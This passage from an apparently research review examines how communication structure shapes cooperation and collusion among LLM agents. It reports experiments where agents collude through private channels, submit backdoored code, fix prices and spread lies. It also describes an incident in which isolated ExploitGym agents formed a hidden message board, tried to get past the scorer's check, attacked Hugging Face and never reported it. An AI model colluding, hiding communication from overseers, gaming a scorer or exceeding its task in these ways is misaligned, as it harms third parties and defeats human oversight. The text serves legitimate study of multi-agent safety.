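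Their ten-player Stag Hunt, which also required unanimity, is a useful check on El Mir and colleagues' result. The stag was worth 20 and the safe hare 12, so an agent needed to be 60% sure that all nine others would join. The group still earned about 81% of the maximum when agents saw no individual choices and 94% when they saw all of them, with no statistically clear trend. The agents were copies of one model, learned after each round how many had hunted the hare, and had a prompt that stressed the benefits of coordinating. Any of these could explain why partial visibility did so little harm.

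Messages are less reliable when agents have something to gain from lying. In a public-goods game with punishment, Madmoun and Lahlou found that one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but lowered average payoffs from 184 to 128. They report that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. With a pool multiplier of 4 instead of 1.6, messages brought contributions to 100% and slightly increased payoffs.

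Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, tested whether liars benefit from an open communication channel. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does at least as well by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Software flipped one choice in ten at random, so a defection could be an accident. When self-interested but mostly truthful agents could exchange messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Agents instructed to deceive broke 84% of their promises, and their partners stopped cooperating.

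In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, the same kind of liar benefited from messaging. When it played with three benevolent agents, its average payoff rose from 3.76 a round without messages to 7.13 with them, while the average payoff for each of the others fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The liar often promised to help clean up and then harvested instead, and the others couldn't exclude it from the harvest. Tirapongprasert and colleagues didn't vary the communication graph, but their results suggest that the ability to cut off a particular agent may matter more than the ability to hear from everyone.

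### The Prisoner's Dilemma on larger networks

In several studies, agents play with their neighbours on a larger graph. The results generally differ modestly between graphs and much more between models.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared a grid of 625 agents, each with four neighbours, with an uneven network of 604 agents, each with between 2 and 16 neighbours. Cooperation averaged 29% on the grid and 31% on the uneven network. Replacing the model on the grid changed the results markedly. Reshuffling neighbours every round lowered cooperation to 24% on the grid but raised it to 36% on the uneven network, so keeping the same neighbours did not consistently increase cooperation.

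Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, gave 50 agents different personalities and found somewhat larger effects. Cooperation was 48% when every agent had four neighbours and 42% in a network dominated by a few hubs. It was 46% in a "small-world" network, which adds random long-distance links to a local pattern, and 37% in a more random version. The four-neighbour network had the least clustering of the four networks by Qiu's measurements, which doesn't fit Qiu's explanation that tight clusters of cooperators made it the most successful.

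The hubs had a stronger effect. Cooperation across the network was 67.5% when Qiu gave the five best-connected agents a cooperative personality, and 28% when they had a hard-headed "commander" personality. Part of this difference comes from the hubs' own choices, which count for more because hubs play more games than other agents. Hiding information about neighbours' recent behaviour reduced cooperation to about 24% in every network, the opposite of its effect in Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game. Imitation could explain both results if Qiu's more cooperative personalities gave their neighbours more cooperative behaviour to copy.

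In *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* (Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026), eight agents could add and drop links as they played. Cooperation was 66% in teams that started as small worlds (6.25 neighbours on average), 70% in those that started with hubs (3.5 neighbours) and 76% in those that started with random links (2.5 neighbours). Cooperating cost money for each neighbour, so teams with random links may have cooperated most because it was cheapest for them. In mixed teams, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi3 at most 37%, a far wider gap than any between networks.

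### Coordination takes time

Communication can hurt a team even when its agents have no reason to defect. In one test in *COOP²*, teams gathered resources and made tools for a shared score, with limits on both moves and real time. The agents worked without messages, under a leader, or after what *COOP²* calls a chain, a discussion in which they spoke in turn.

| Team | No messages | Leader and workers | Speaking in turn |
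| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 3 agents, GPT-5.4 | 809 | 267 | 182 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4 | 691 | 230 | 35 |
| 6 agents, GPT-5.4-mini | 87 | 142 | 27 |
| 6 agents, Llama-4-Scout | 33 | 51 | 20 |

A leader helped the six-agent teams of weaker models but hurt those running on GPT-5.4, whose members already made workable plans alone. Taking turns to speak used the most time. Six GPT-5.4 agents completed 68 moves without messages but only 21 when they took turns speaking. They also made fewer attempts at tasks they lacked the tools for when they spoke in turn, so the discussion improved some decisions. The scores varied widely over only five runs per setting, and the ranking might change if talking took less time.

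Teams can't complete some tasks without communicating. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested teams of 4 to 100 agents that could message only their neighbours, and found that only fully connected teams reached consensus consistently.

### Whether collusion would be as fragile

A conspiracy resembles a Stag Hunt if it needs every member to take part and anyone who acts alone loses out. In that case, conditions that discourage desirable cooperation might also discourage collusion. This is an inference, since none of these experiments included a coalition whose goal conflicted with its team's.

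If the inference holds, an overseer could deter some plots by reminding agents that they can't see what all their colleagues are saying or doing. The risk of punishment would add to the effect. If an agent lost 10 points for joining a failed hunt, instead of scoring zero, it would need to be 65% sure that everyone else would join, up from 30%. An agent that pretended to go along with a plot and then refused could also wreck it, as the planted defector did, although some of the others might keep trying.

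Small coalitions would be harder to deter, since two colluders who share an edge have no unseen partners to worry about. Copies of one model may also need little reassurance about their partners, as in Ilami and Heydari's Stag Hunt. If colluders are tempted to cheat one another, hiding their choices could even help the conspiracy, because they would see less cheating to imitate.

Warnings about unseen colleagues would also reach honest agents. In El Mir and colleagues' explicit ring, there was no collusion to prevent, and the group still failed to catch the stag in 95% of rounds.

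## Experiments on collusion inside LLM teams

Researchers have studied collusion by giving two members of a team a private channel, letting agents choose their own partners, and letting rival sellers message one another. It's easy to get agents to talk in ways that look collusive, but the colluders don't consistently gain from it. Only one of the studies changes the communication graph while keeping the rest of the team the same.

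### How to measure a coalition's gain

In that study, *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues give teams tasks with a known score. In the main task, six agents represent software engineers and divide up a list of jobs, such as building a feature or testing it. Each agent knows its own engineer's skills and free time, but not the others'. The agents discuss who should do what, then each claims one job or none. The team gains points for every job claimed, and more for urgent ones. It loses points when a job goes to an engineer without the skills or time for it, and when two agents claim the same job.

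The team's score is therefore a sum of rewards, with a part credited to each agent:

F = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₆

Splitting the score lets the researchers calculate each agent's regret, which is the highest reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice, minus the reward it did earn. The coalition advantage is the average regret of the agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of those inside it.

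In a hypothetical team of four agents, A and B form a coalition and mislead C and D about which jobs are free.

| Agent | Reward earned | Best reward available | Regret |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A (coalition) | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B (coalition) | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| D | 5 | 8 | 3 |

The coalition's average regret is 0.5 and the others' is 4, so the coalition advantage is 3.5. If the four best choices are all different jobs, the team could have scored 33 instead of 24.

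C and D might have chosen just as badly without anyone misleading them. Nakamura and colleagues therefore run the same problem with and without a private channel and measure how much the advantage changes.

A second language model, the judge, separately rates the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion). Neither score is enough alone. The judge would flag agents that plot but fail to act on it, even though nobody was harmed. Agents can also gain at their colleagues' expense while their messages sound like ordinary planning.

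Three people rated 36 of the conversations to check the judge. The judge agreed with the human consensus on whether collusion occurred about as well as a single person did. It seemed less reliable on whether agents had tried to tamper with other agents' decisions, although 36 conversations are too few to be sure of the difference.

### Two ordinary agents with a private channel

Nakamura and colleagues picked two of the six agents at random and gave them a channel that the other four couldn't read. In the "unprompted" runs, the pair had the same instructions as the other agents, with no suggestion that they use the channel to collude. In the "prompted" runs, the researchers told the pair to maximise their own combined reward. The researchers tested 19 models.

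| | Unprompted | Prompted |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Models in which the pair gained a coalition advantage | 57.9% | 79% |
| Models with clearly more collusive talk | 10.5% | 79% |

Nakamura and colleagues call it "hidden collusion" when a coalition gains an advantage but the judge sees little sign of collusion in the messages. They call it "collusion on paper" when agents discuss colluding but then make choices that don't benefit them. In the unprompted column, hidden collusion seems to be common and collusion on paper rare.

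The significance tests in the paper's appendix suggest the reverse. Averaged over the 19 models, with ten pairs of runs per model, the private channel raised the judge's score by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). It raised the coalition advantage by 0.31, but the interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true effect could be zero or negative.

The two sets of results don't conflict. The 57.9% figure is 11 of the 19 models. If the channel had no effect on rewards, each model would be about equally likely to gain or lose, and 11 or more would gain about a third of the time by chance. The 10.5% figure means that only two models' conversations changed a lot, and small increases in many of the others would still raise the average.

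The prompted result is much harder to attribute to chance. If each model were equally likely to gain or not, 15 or more of 19 would gain only about 1% of the time. So a private channel alone mostly leads to talk of collusion without gains, while adding an instruction to favour the coalition usually leads to both.

Some models may still collude in their actions without being told to. When the researchers ran GPT-4.1-mini on 50 problems instead of ten, the channel increased its pairs' advantage by an average of 2.18 points (interval 0.07 to 4.30). But they chose this model because it had shown a large gain in the first ten runs, so the estimate is probably too high if the 50 include those runs. Its conversations also became slightly more collusive, so it is a less clear example of hidden collusion than the first results suggested.

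Kimi-K2-Instruct is an example of collusion on paper. Its pairs made underhand plans in the private channel but gained little, even when allowed to choose first, because they passed over better jobs that were still free. Telling them to deceive and manipulate their colleagues produced a smaller advantage than telling them to maximise the pair's reward. Across all the models, Nakamura and colleagues found no reliable relationship between how much more collusive a model's talk became and how much it gained, so an overseer can't estimate the damage from the amount of suspicious talk.

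It is also unclear how much of the talk was harmful. Two agents who privately agree that one will write the code and the other will test it may just be coordinating well. A judge could find the same conversation more suspicious because it was in a private channel, which could account for part of the half-point increase.

The private channel also changes two things at once, since it gives two agents an extra opportunity to talk and hides what they say. A cleaner test would compare the private channel with an extra channel that the other four agents could read. In a later test, reporting the pair's plans to the whole team removed most of a prompted coalition's advantage, which is some evidence that secrecy matters.

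The researchers also knew which two agents to examine. An overseer without that knowledge would have to check 45 pairs in a team of ten, and some would appear to have an advantage by chance.

### Changing the graph around a coalition

When Nakamura and colleagues repeated the private-channel test with different graphs for the team's other communication, the fully connected team was the least susceptible to unprompted collusion. This may be because its members can already reach one another, so a private channel adds secrecy but no new connection. In a sparse graph, the channel may also link two agents that otherwise couldn't talk directly.

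In another experiment, the researchers told coalitions to use one persuasion tactic on their colleagues. Under "authority", a colluder acted as the organiser. Under "misdirection", it claimed that a choice favouring the coalition was good for everyone, and under "reciprocity", it presented such a choice as part of a fair exchange. The table gives the coalition's average regret across three models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o-mini and Kimi-K2-Instruct), where lower regret is better for the colluders.

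| Graph | No tactic | Authority | Misdirection | Reciprocity |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Star | 7.3 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 6.0 |
| Fully connected group | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Random graph | 3.3 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

Every persuasion tactic helped the coalition on average in the star but hurt it in the random graph. The worst case was Kimi-K2-Instruct using reciprocity in the random graph, where the coalition's regret was 2.77 times as high as with no tactic. The tactics may have hurt the coalition by distracting its members from picking good jobs for themselves or by prompting other agents to change their plans.

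Coalitions in the star had the highest regret to begin with, so they had the most room to improve. With a tactic, average regret was almost the same in the star (about 5.3) and the fully connected group (about 5.2). The larger improvement in the star therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the star makes agents easier to persuade.

The results also varied widely between runs. With GPT-4o-mini in the star and no tactic, the coalition's regret ranged from 0 to 20.2, so a few unlucky runs without a tactic could make any tactic look effective. The averages combine coalitions that held the hub with those that held only leaves, a difference that mattered a great deal in experiments with planted errors.

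A third experiment tested whether colluders could spread a lie. In a meeting-scheduling task, they falsely told the team that one member was unavailable. On most of the communication graphs, a larger share of honest agents believed the claim as the number of colluders increased. The team's total reward changed less. A false belief about one person's calendar affects only some of the meetings, and agents may still choose a workable time for the rest.

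Nakamura and colleagues also ran a variation in which each liar made a claim about a different victim, testing it on stars, fully connected groups, lines and three kinds of random graph. More liars generally reduced the team's performance, but honest agents often rejected the claims in the star and the fully connected group. The researchers attribute this to the short distances between agents, which make it easier to check a claim with others. That explanation fits the fully connected group better than the star, where a leaf can check a claim only through the hub.

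The two versions also differ in how many sources support each claim. Five liars who talk about the same victim appear to confirm one another, but if each talks about a different victim, every lie has only one source. If belief spreads by complex contagion, the number of agents repeating the same lie can matter more than the number of liars in the team. An independent source of facts can remove this advantage. In a later test, giving agents a record of the victim's real availability ended the false belief.

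### Control over something the team needs

The position that helped colluders most in *Colosseum* was that of the provisioner, the agent that controlled the central stock of supplies in a simulated hospital. Most agents ran departments and scheduled patients. Everyone shared the main channel, so the provisioner had no more connections in the communication graph than anyone else.

Nakamura and colleagues gave each coalition one of three goals: to favour itself without noticeably harming the hospital, to favour itself regardless of the harm, or to do as much damage as possible. Coalitions that included the provisioner reliably achieved these goals with all three models. Coalitions made up only of departments often failed, and they did less damage when damage was the goal.

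A coalition with the provisioner could also favour its own members while leaving the hospital's total score close to normal, so an overseer watching only the total would miss the favouritism. Because the provisioner's power came from deciding who received supplies, a map of who controls each resource would show the risk more clearly than the communication graph.

### When agents choose their own partners

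In *Colosseum*, the researchers decided which agents could collude, but in other experiments the agents decided this themselves. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, Za, Panos and colleagues (2025) simulated a software team in which some agents had an incentive to submit code with a back door, a hidden flaw that lets an attacker in. Agents could ask particular colleagues to review their code.

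Six of the seven models tested responded to the incentive by submitting impaired code in 35% to 76% of attempts. GPT-5 largely refused, submitting impaired code at most 10% of the time. Saboteurs running on models from the GPT, Gemini and Claude families sent 29% to 39% of their review requests to other saboteurs, compared with the 20% expected if they had chosen at random.

This is the most direct evidence that agents with a shared incentive seek each other out. But more than 60% of the requests went to other colleagues, and a preference for a reviewer doesn't prove an agreement, since a saboteur might favour colleagues who seem lenient. Za and colleagues describe the pattern only as possible selective coordination. Whatever the motive, a rule that lets authors pick their reviewers also lets them shape the part of the graph that is supposed to check their work. Random assignment would return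 the share of requests that go to agents with the same incentive to 20%.

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) studied an earlier step, whether agents would accept a secret channel at all. They offered one to agents in two four-player games, a bluffing card game and a game in which players harvested apples and had to keep a shared river clean. They told the agents that the channel was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted had to name a partner, and the channel opened only if the partner also agreed. In a second version, the researchers offered a secret hint about strategy instead.

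Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while the other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. But the choice of partner often stopped an alliance from forming. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of a channel, but only 30% of its channels opened, compared with 23% for DeepSeek-R1. Both models tended to choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner, which turned down every invitation.

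A few agents that refuse secret alliances can therefore keep the actual graph from gaining edges, at least when each offer allows only one invitation. An agent that could have invited another after a refusal would probably have found a willing partner, since most of the other models accepted.

The refusals also depended on wording. When Zeng and Rudzicz described the same tools neutrally, without calling them unfair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the openly unfair offer but accepted the neutral one.

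Zeng and Rudzicz count any acceptance as a failure, but accepting a neutrally described messaging tool seems fairly innocent. How agents use it matters more. In games played by four small open-weight models, members of an alliance coordinated against the other players, which produced lasting gaps in scores. Those games used only three random seeds and didn't include the stronger models. The players were also competitors with no assigned team task, so this is collusion only in Hammond and colleagues' broader sense.

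### Sellers who can message one another

The auction studies also concern rivals. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five LLM buyers and five LLM sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers, which made the sellers a fully connected network. In others, the sellers could not message each other, so their network had no edges.

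The table gives the results for sellers running on GPT-4.1. In the "overseer" sessions, another agent read the sellers' messages and could limit the messages to five characters if the sellers appeared to be colluding. In the "pressure" sessions, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission sellers that didn't maintain healthy profit margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
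| :- | :- | :- |
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers who could send messages showed more intent to coordinate in their private reasoning and asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. But they earned less in total. A rough calculation from the averages gives about 43 trades with messages and 79 without, so the higher prices seem to have lost them many sales. The profit estimates are uncertain, and their confidence intervals overlap.

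Nakamura and colleagues would place this between collusion on paper and actual collusion. The sellers acted on their plans, but the plans were bad for them. Buyers could still suffer because they faced higher asking prices and fewer chances to trade. An overseer who looked for colluders by checking who had profited would miss such cases.

The overseer lowered prices when nobody was pressing the sellers for profit, but under pressure, prices were almost the same with or without the overseer. The experiment can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the five-character limit, which reduced what sellers could say to one another without changing who could message whom. Some sellers kept trying to signal to one another even under the limit. Pressure might also have made each seller independently hold out for a high price, which would raise prices without collusion.

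*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes a smaller auction, with three buyers and three sellers, in which any trader could privately message any other. The agents' only goal was to maximise their own profit. The model o3 read the logs and scored each game for anti-competitive conduct. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. o3 was also one of the 13 models that traded, so it scored its own conduct as well.

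The most relevant result for the communication graph is that removing the edges between sellers didn't end collusion. When traders could not message others on the same side of the market, sellers made deals with individual buyers instead, agreeing on matching bids and asks so that they would trade with each other ahead of their rivals. The study gives examples of this from four models but not how often it happened, so removing those edges may still have greatly reduced collusion overall.

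Agents can also influence each other through the prices they set. In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), three LLM agents set prices for competing firms. In 26 of 48 runs, one firm's past prices helped to predict both of the others', a star-shaped pattern of influence. In five of GPT-5's six runs, every firm's prices helped to predict every other's. Nobody assigned these patterns, which describe how the firms behaved and not who could message whom. An overseer who finds a star in a team's behaviour therefore can't conclude that the team communicated through a hub.

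### Coalitions with and without a leader

Several of these experiments involve coalitions of two agents. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, simulated a much larger one, with 100 malicious agents among 900 ordinary users. The malicious agents tried to spread misinformation on a social network and sell fraudulent products on a shopping site. In the centralised version, a leader monitored progress and told the others what to do. In the decentralised version, each agent saw what its partners had posted and decided for itself whether to support it.

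The leaderless groups did more harm in both settings, collecting more likes and reposts for false stories and making more sales and profit from fraud. Ren and colleagues think the leader made its followers behave too similarly, while independent agents tried a wider range of approaches and learned from what worked.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the error experiments, in which a bad hub did the most damage, because a hub can be well placed to mislead a team even if it is a poor way to run a conspiracy. The hubs in those experiments sent messages directly to honest agents, who had few or no other sources. Ren and colleagues' leader instructed only its fellow conspirators, and ordinary users saw posts through a recommendation system in both versions.

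The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the star graph, because the two versions differ in who makes decisions, how agents divide up the work and what information they receive, as well as in who communicates with whom. A star might do just as well if its leader passed on information without giving orders. The agents ran mainly on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that may make a poor leader. A stronger model might give its followers more varied and useful instructions.

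In another test in the same study, Ren and colleagues stopped malicious agents from reading one another's reflections on which tactics had worked, as they normally did. Without these shared reflections, the group did less harm and adapted less well to countermeasures. This supports the idea that communication helps a large coalition, but it doesn't show whether any particular communication structure helps most.

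### How much of this evidence isolates the graph

Very little of this research isolates the effect of communication structure. The code-review study varied the model and let agents choose their reviewers, but it didn't compare graphs. Agrawal and colleagues compared fully connected sellers with sellers who couldn't communicate, which tests whether messages matter but not how agents should be connected. The smaller auction experiment removed some edges but didn't report how the rate of collusion changed, and Ren and colleagues changed the leadership and the structure at the same time.

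In the remaining study, *Colosseum*, Nakamura and colleagues compared stars, fully connected groups, lines and random graphs while keeping the models and tasks the same. Its clearest results on graph structure are about how well colluders can persuade or mislead other agents, but those results are noisy. None of the experiments compared a plain ring or a hierarchy with the other structures.

Even *Colosseum* can't test one of the main predictions from the mathematical models, that an honest hub stops the leaves of a star from planning together. It gave each coalition a private channel, so the colluders never had to plan through the hub. A test would need to give two leaves a shared secret goal but no private channel, then compare them with two neighbours in a ring, two workers under one manager and two members of a fully connected group. If the hub is an obstacle, the leaves should have the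 most trouble agreeing on a plan.

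## What isolated agents did when they found a shared channel

In the collusion experiments, researchers either gave agents a private channel or offered them one. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a place to leave messages for each other and turned it into a shared message board. Within three days they had coordinators, delegated work and rules for vetoing one another's actions, and hundreds of them were attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is an example of the structure agents may build when nobody designs one, but nobody has repeated it with a different communication graph, so we don't know how much a star or a ring would have changed what happened.

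### From no edges to a shared board

From 7 July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, with no edges in the communication graph, but the isolation failed. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 had joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues. Their records cover a little over 90% of the board's activity.

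Most of the agents never found the board. Those that did usually had a reason to look for help, because an estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible as posed. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The board began late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task posted a request for ideas. After three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. The board was busiest on the evening of 11 July, when 572 agents were on it at once. This meant 163,306 pairs of agents could read each other's posts, although the intended communication graph connected no agents.

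Agents at OpenAI had already used a similar channel in June, when they left each other messages on a shared server. OpenAI erased that message board on 6 July when it replaced the server, but this didn't remove the agents' reasons for wanting one. The ExploitGym runs began at about 21:00 on 7 July, and some of the new agents were exchanging messages within 20 hours.

### From open requests to personal mailboxes

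At first, agents often posted questions to nobody in particular. Over the week, answers, ideas and other information outnumbered questions and requests by about two to one. Agents also began to address each other by name. At least 24,778 of about 63,000 text messages (39%) were replies that named a sender or a recipient. Wijk and colleagues suspect that their strict counting rule missed many more.

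As the board filled up, the right message became hard to find. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries alone took up 14 megabytes. One agent created a mailbox, a folder on the board where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently without knowing of the first, and told its colleagues how to use it. By 11 July this second mailbox held 12 entries. Other agents copied the practice. One saw a colleague's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and made its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

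Mailboxes changed which messages agents were likely to read, but they weren't private, since other agents could open them. In principle the board still connected everyone, but no agent could keep up with all of it, so the graph of who actually read whose messages was probably much sparser than a fully connected one.

### Coordinators that nobody appointed

About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived that had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger remaining budget, so it could run longer. The founder gave it a file of notes and unfinished projects, and the newcomer became a central coordinator. It sent about 10% of all work assignments made while it was active. Its share fell from about 20% on 9 July to 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators were directing the attack on Hugging Face.

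Agents that accepted the coordinator's assignments often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to the coordinator. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be between about 17% and 48%.

The other figures are also uncertain because AI agents did most of the reading behind them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident, and the investigators caught them making errors. Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI summaries may exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the activity was.

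Even if the numbers are accurate, they show only a loose hierarchy. An agent on the board could take work from a coordinator, choose its own, or post directly to everyone, so no coordinator controlled the flow of messages the way the root of a strict hierarchy or the hub of a star network does.

About 95% of the agents ran on the same model, an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, so differences in ability probably don't explain who became a coordinator. The founder's successor had more time than most and a head start from the notes. Another agent became a leading coordinator of the attack after making one of the attack's main breakthroughs.

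An agent's manner may also create a hub. *How Communication Modalities Shape Topology in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* covers 97 discussions in which researchers varied the agents' prompts. It uses the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly replies were distributed, where 0 means all agents have equal shares and values near 1 mean one agent has almost everything. Groups of like-minded agents scored 0.026. A single agent with a negative outlook raised the score to 0.385, close to the 0.40 we calculate from the number of links each agent has in a ten-agent star. One agent's prompt can therefore make a team's actual communication graph resemble a star.

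### Rules for holding and vetoing

Agents that shared files and tools soon interfered with each other's work. They adopted labels such as HOLD, VETO, STOP and "owner" to show who was responsible and when others should wait. In one team, only one agent was supposed to change a particular shared file. When the file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and held off on making its own changes.

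The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, received no answer and went ahead. Other agents ignored holds, and one agent complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a hold.

Vetoes occasionally prevented harm. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first dropped the idea. But agents could also treat the lack of a veto as permission. One that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that no HOLD prevented it from using them.

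No agent is known to have reported the misconduct to a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered reporting it, but none followed through. Some thought reporting wasn't part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. So having 1,200 agents that could have reported misconduct gave OpenAI no protection.

By 13 July, agents also had trouble telling who had written what, because anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, so that readers could check that two messages had the same author. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages in total. Dolev's method for reaching agreement despite liars requires recipients to know the route a message took, but on an open board without signatures, they can't even be sure who sent it.

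### Costly favours and a shared mistake

Agents on the board didn't seem to free-ride. Many shared discoveries that were no use for their own tasks, and some risked ruining their own runs with experiments that would show the others how the scoring worked. Coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers with little budget left. When one volunteer tried to postpone an experiment, another agent urged it to "please honor commit", and the volunteer appears to have gone ahead.

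This is much more generous than the behaviour in Ilami and Heydari's public-goods game, where agents who saw everyone's choices kept most of their tokens. One likely reason is that many of these agents had little to lose by helping, because they had already seen an answer obtained by illegitimate means and believed that this disqualified them. Agents with more to lose could be less willing to help. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments cancelled its own attempt minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its score greater than the benefit.

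The agents were wrong about disqualification. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce a correct flag without solving the task. The published description of ExploitGym includes a check on how an agent obtained its flag, and agents assumed that OpenAI's scorer would run it, but OpenAI's version had no such check. The founder passed this assumption to its successor, which then gave out hundreds of assignments, mostly aimed at getting past the check. The attack on Hugging Face was largely a search for clues about the scorer. The belief spread only partly through an error cascade, since agents could also have reached it by reading the ExploitGym paper themselves.

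Agents corrected some other mistakes quickly. When their working environments restarted without warning, some agents blamed memory errors, but that theory lost support once others reported restarts without memory errors. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come, and others soon showed it was wrong. Agents could check these claims against their own experience, but they could not see how the scorer worked. In the experiments with planted errors, too, dense graphs seemed most useful when agents could check a claim themselves.

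### Why so many joined at once

For about 32 hours, from the afternoon of 9 July to the evening of 10 July, about 22% of the agents on the board were working on the attack. The share then rose to about 92% over roughly 13 hours. This looks like a bank run, in which every withdrawal gives the remaining customers a stronger reason to withdraw. Graber argues that such a rush could have happened without agents imitating each other.

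The argument uses a mean field game, a model of many interchangeable players who respond to the state of the whole group and not to particular individuals. In its simplest version, an agent attacks only if

belief × reach > (1 − belief) × hazard

- Belief is the probability, in the agent's view, that the scorer checks how it got its flag.
- Reach is the rate at which an attacker expects to find a way round that check.
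- Hazard is the rate at which an attacker expects to be caught and score zero.

An agent that is sure there is no check has nothing to gain from attacking, because it can simply submit the flag. The more strongly an agent believes in the check, the more an attack seems worth the risk. The lowest belief at which attacking pays is

hazard / (hazard + reach)

When someone posts a discovery that makes the attack more promising, reach rises and this threshold falls for everyone. In the version that Graber finds explains participation best, hazard starts at ten times reach, and each of six public discoveries doubles reach. The last column below comes from the spread of beliefs Graber fitted to the incident, since nobody measured the agents' actual beliefs.

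| Discoveries posted | Time of the latest (UTC) | Belief needed to join | Agents at least that sure, in the model |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | – | 91% | about 19% |
| 1 | 10 July, 09:40 | 83% | about 21% |
| 2 | 10 July, 11:55 | 71% | about 26% |
| 3 | 11 July, 04:40 | 56% | about 35% |
| 4 | 11 July, 08:20 | 38% | about 49% |
| 5 | 11 July, 11:10 | 24% | about 67% |
| 6 | 11 July, 16:00 | 14% | about 85% |

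The agents most convinced that the check exists start early, which explains the long period at 22%. The rest join in batches as the threshold falls. Unlike in complex contagion, an agent only needs to know what the group has discovered, not how many others have joined.

This version reproduces five of the six features that Graber tried to match, including the early level, the timing of the rush and the total number of attackers. Its error is about half that of a plain S-shaped curve. The comparison favors the model because it has five adjustable parameters and is given the times of the discoveries, while the curve has three and no information about the discoveries.

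A model without imitation can fit the data well even if some agents did imitate others. Wijk and colleagues used AI to analyze the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and the results mostly support Graber. The analysis tagged 97 agents as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, 25 as following a direct assignment and 21 as wanting to help their peers. But at least one agent gave other agents' participation as a reason to continue with an attack it knew was out of scope: "task impossible, peers doing it".

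### What the model leaves out

Graber's model can't produce the discoveries themselves. In one test, Graber assumed that agents would make discoveries faster as more of them attacked. But with no attackers at the start, there were no discoveries to attract any. Agents also had an incentive to wait for others to do the work. When a rush occurred, the growth in capability that was supposed to cause it typically came about 20 hours too late. Even when Graber added a group of early attackers by hand, no version matched the early level, the timing and the total together.

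In the real incident, the discoveries came from a few central agents and the agents they delegated work to. Graber therefore divides the participants into about a dozen producers, about a hundred replicators who tested the discoveries and packaged them for others, and about 700 responders who used the results. The model covers only the responders.

The agents that reproduced others' discoveries may have mattered more than their number suggests. One agent made the discovery at 04:40 on 11 July, but hundreds of others changed course only after a second agent had reproduced it and posted the result, as we would expect if agents wanted confirmation from two sources. At least three agents seem to have succeeded with another technique before the agent whose version spread, but none of them appears to have posted easy-to-use instructions. Being able to reach everyone may therefore not have been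 enough to spread a technique.

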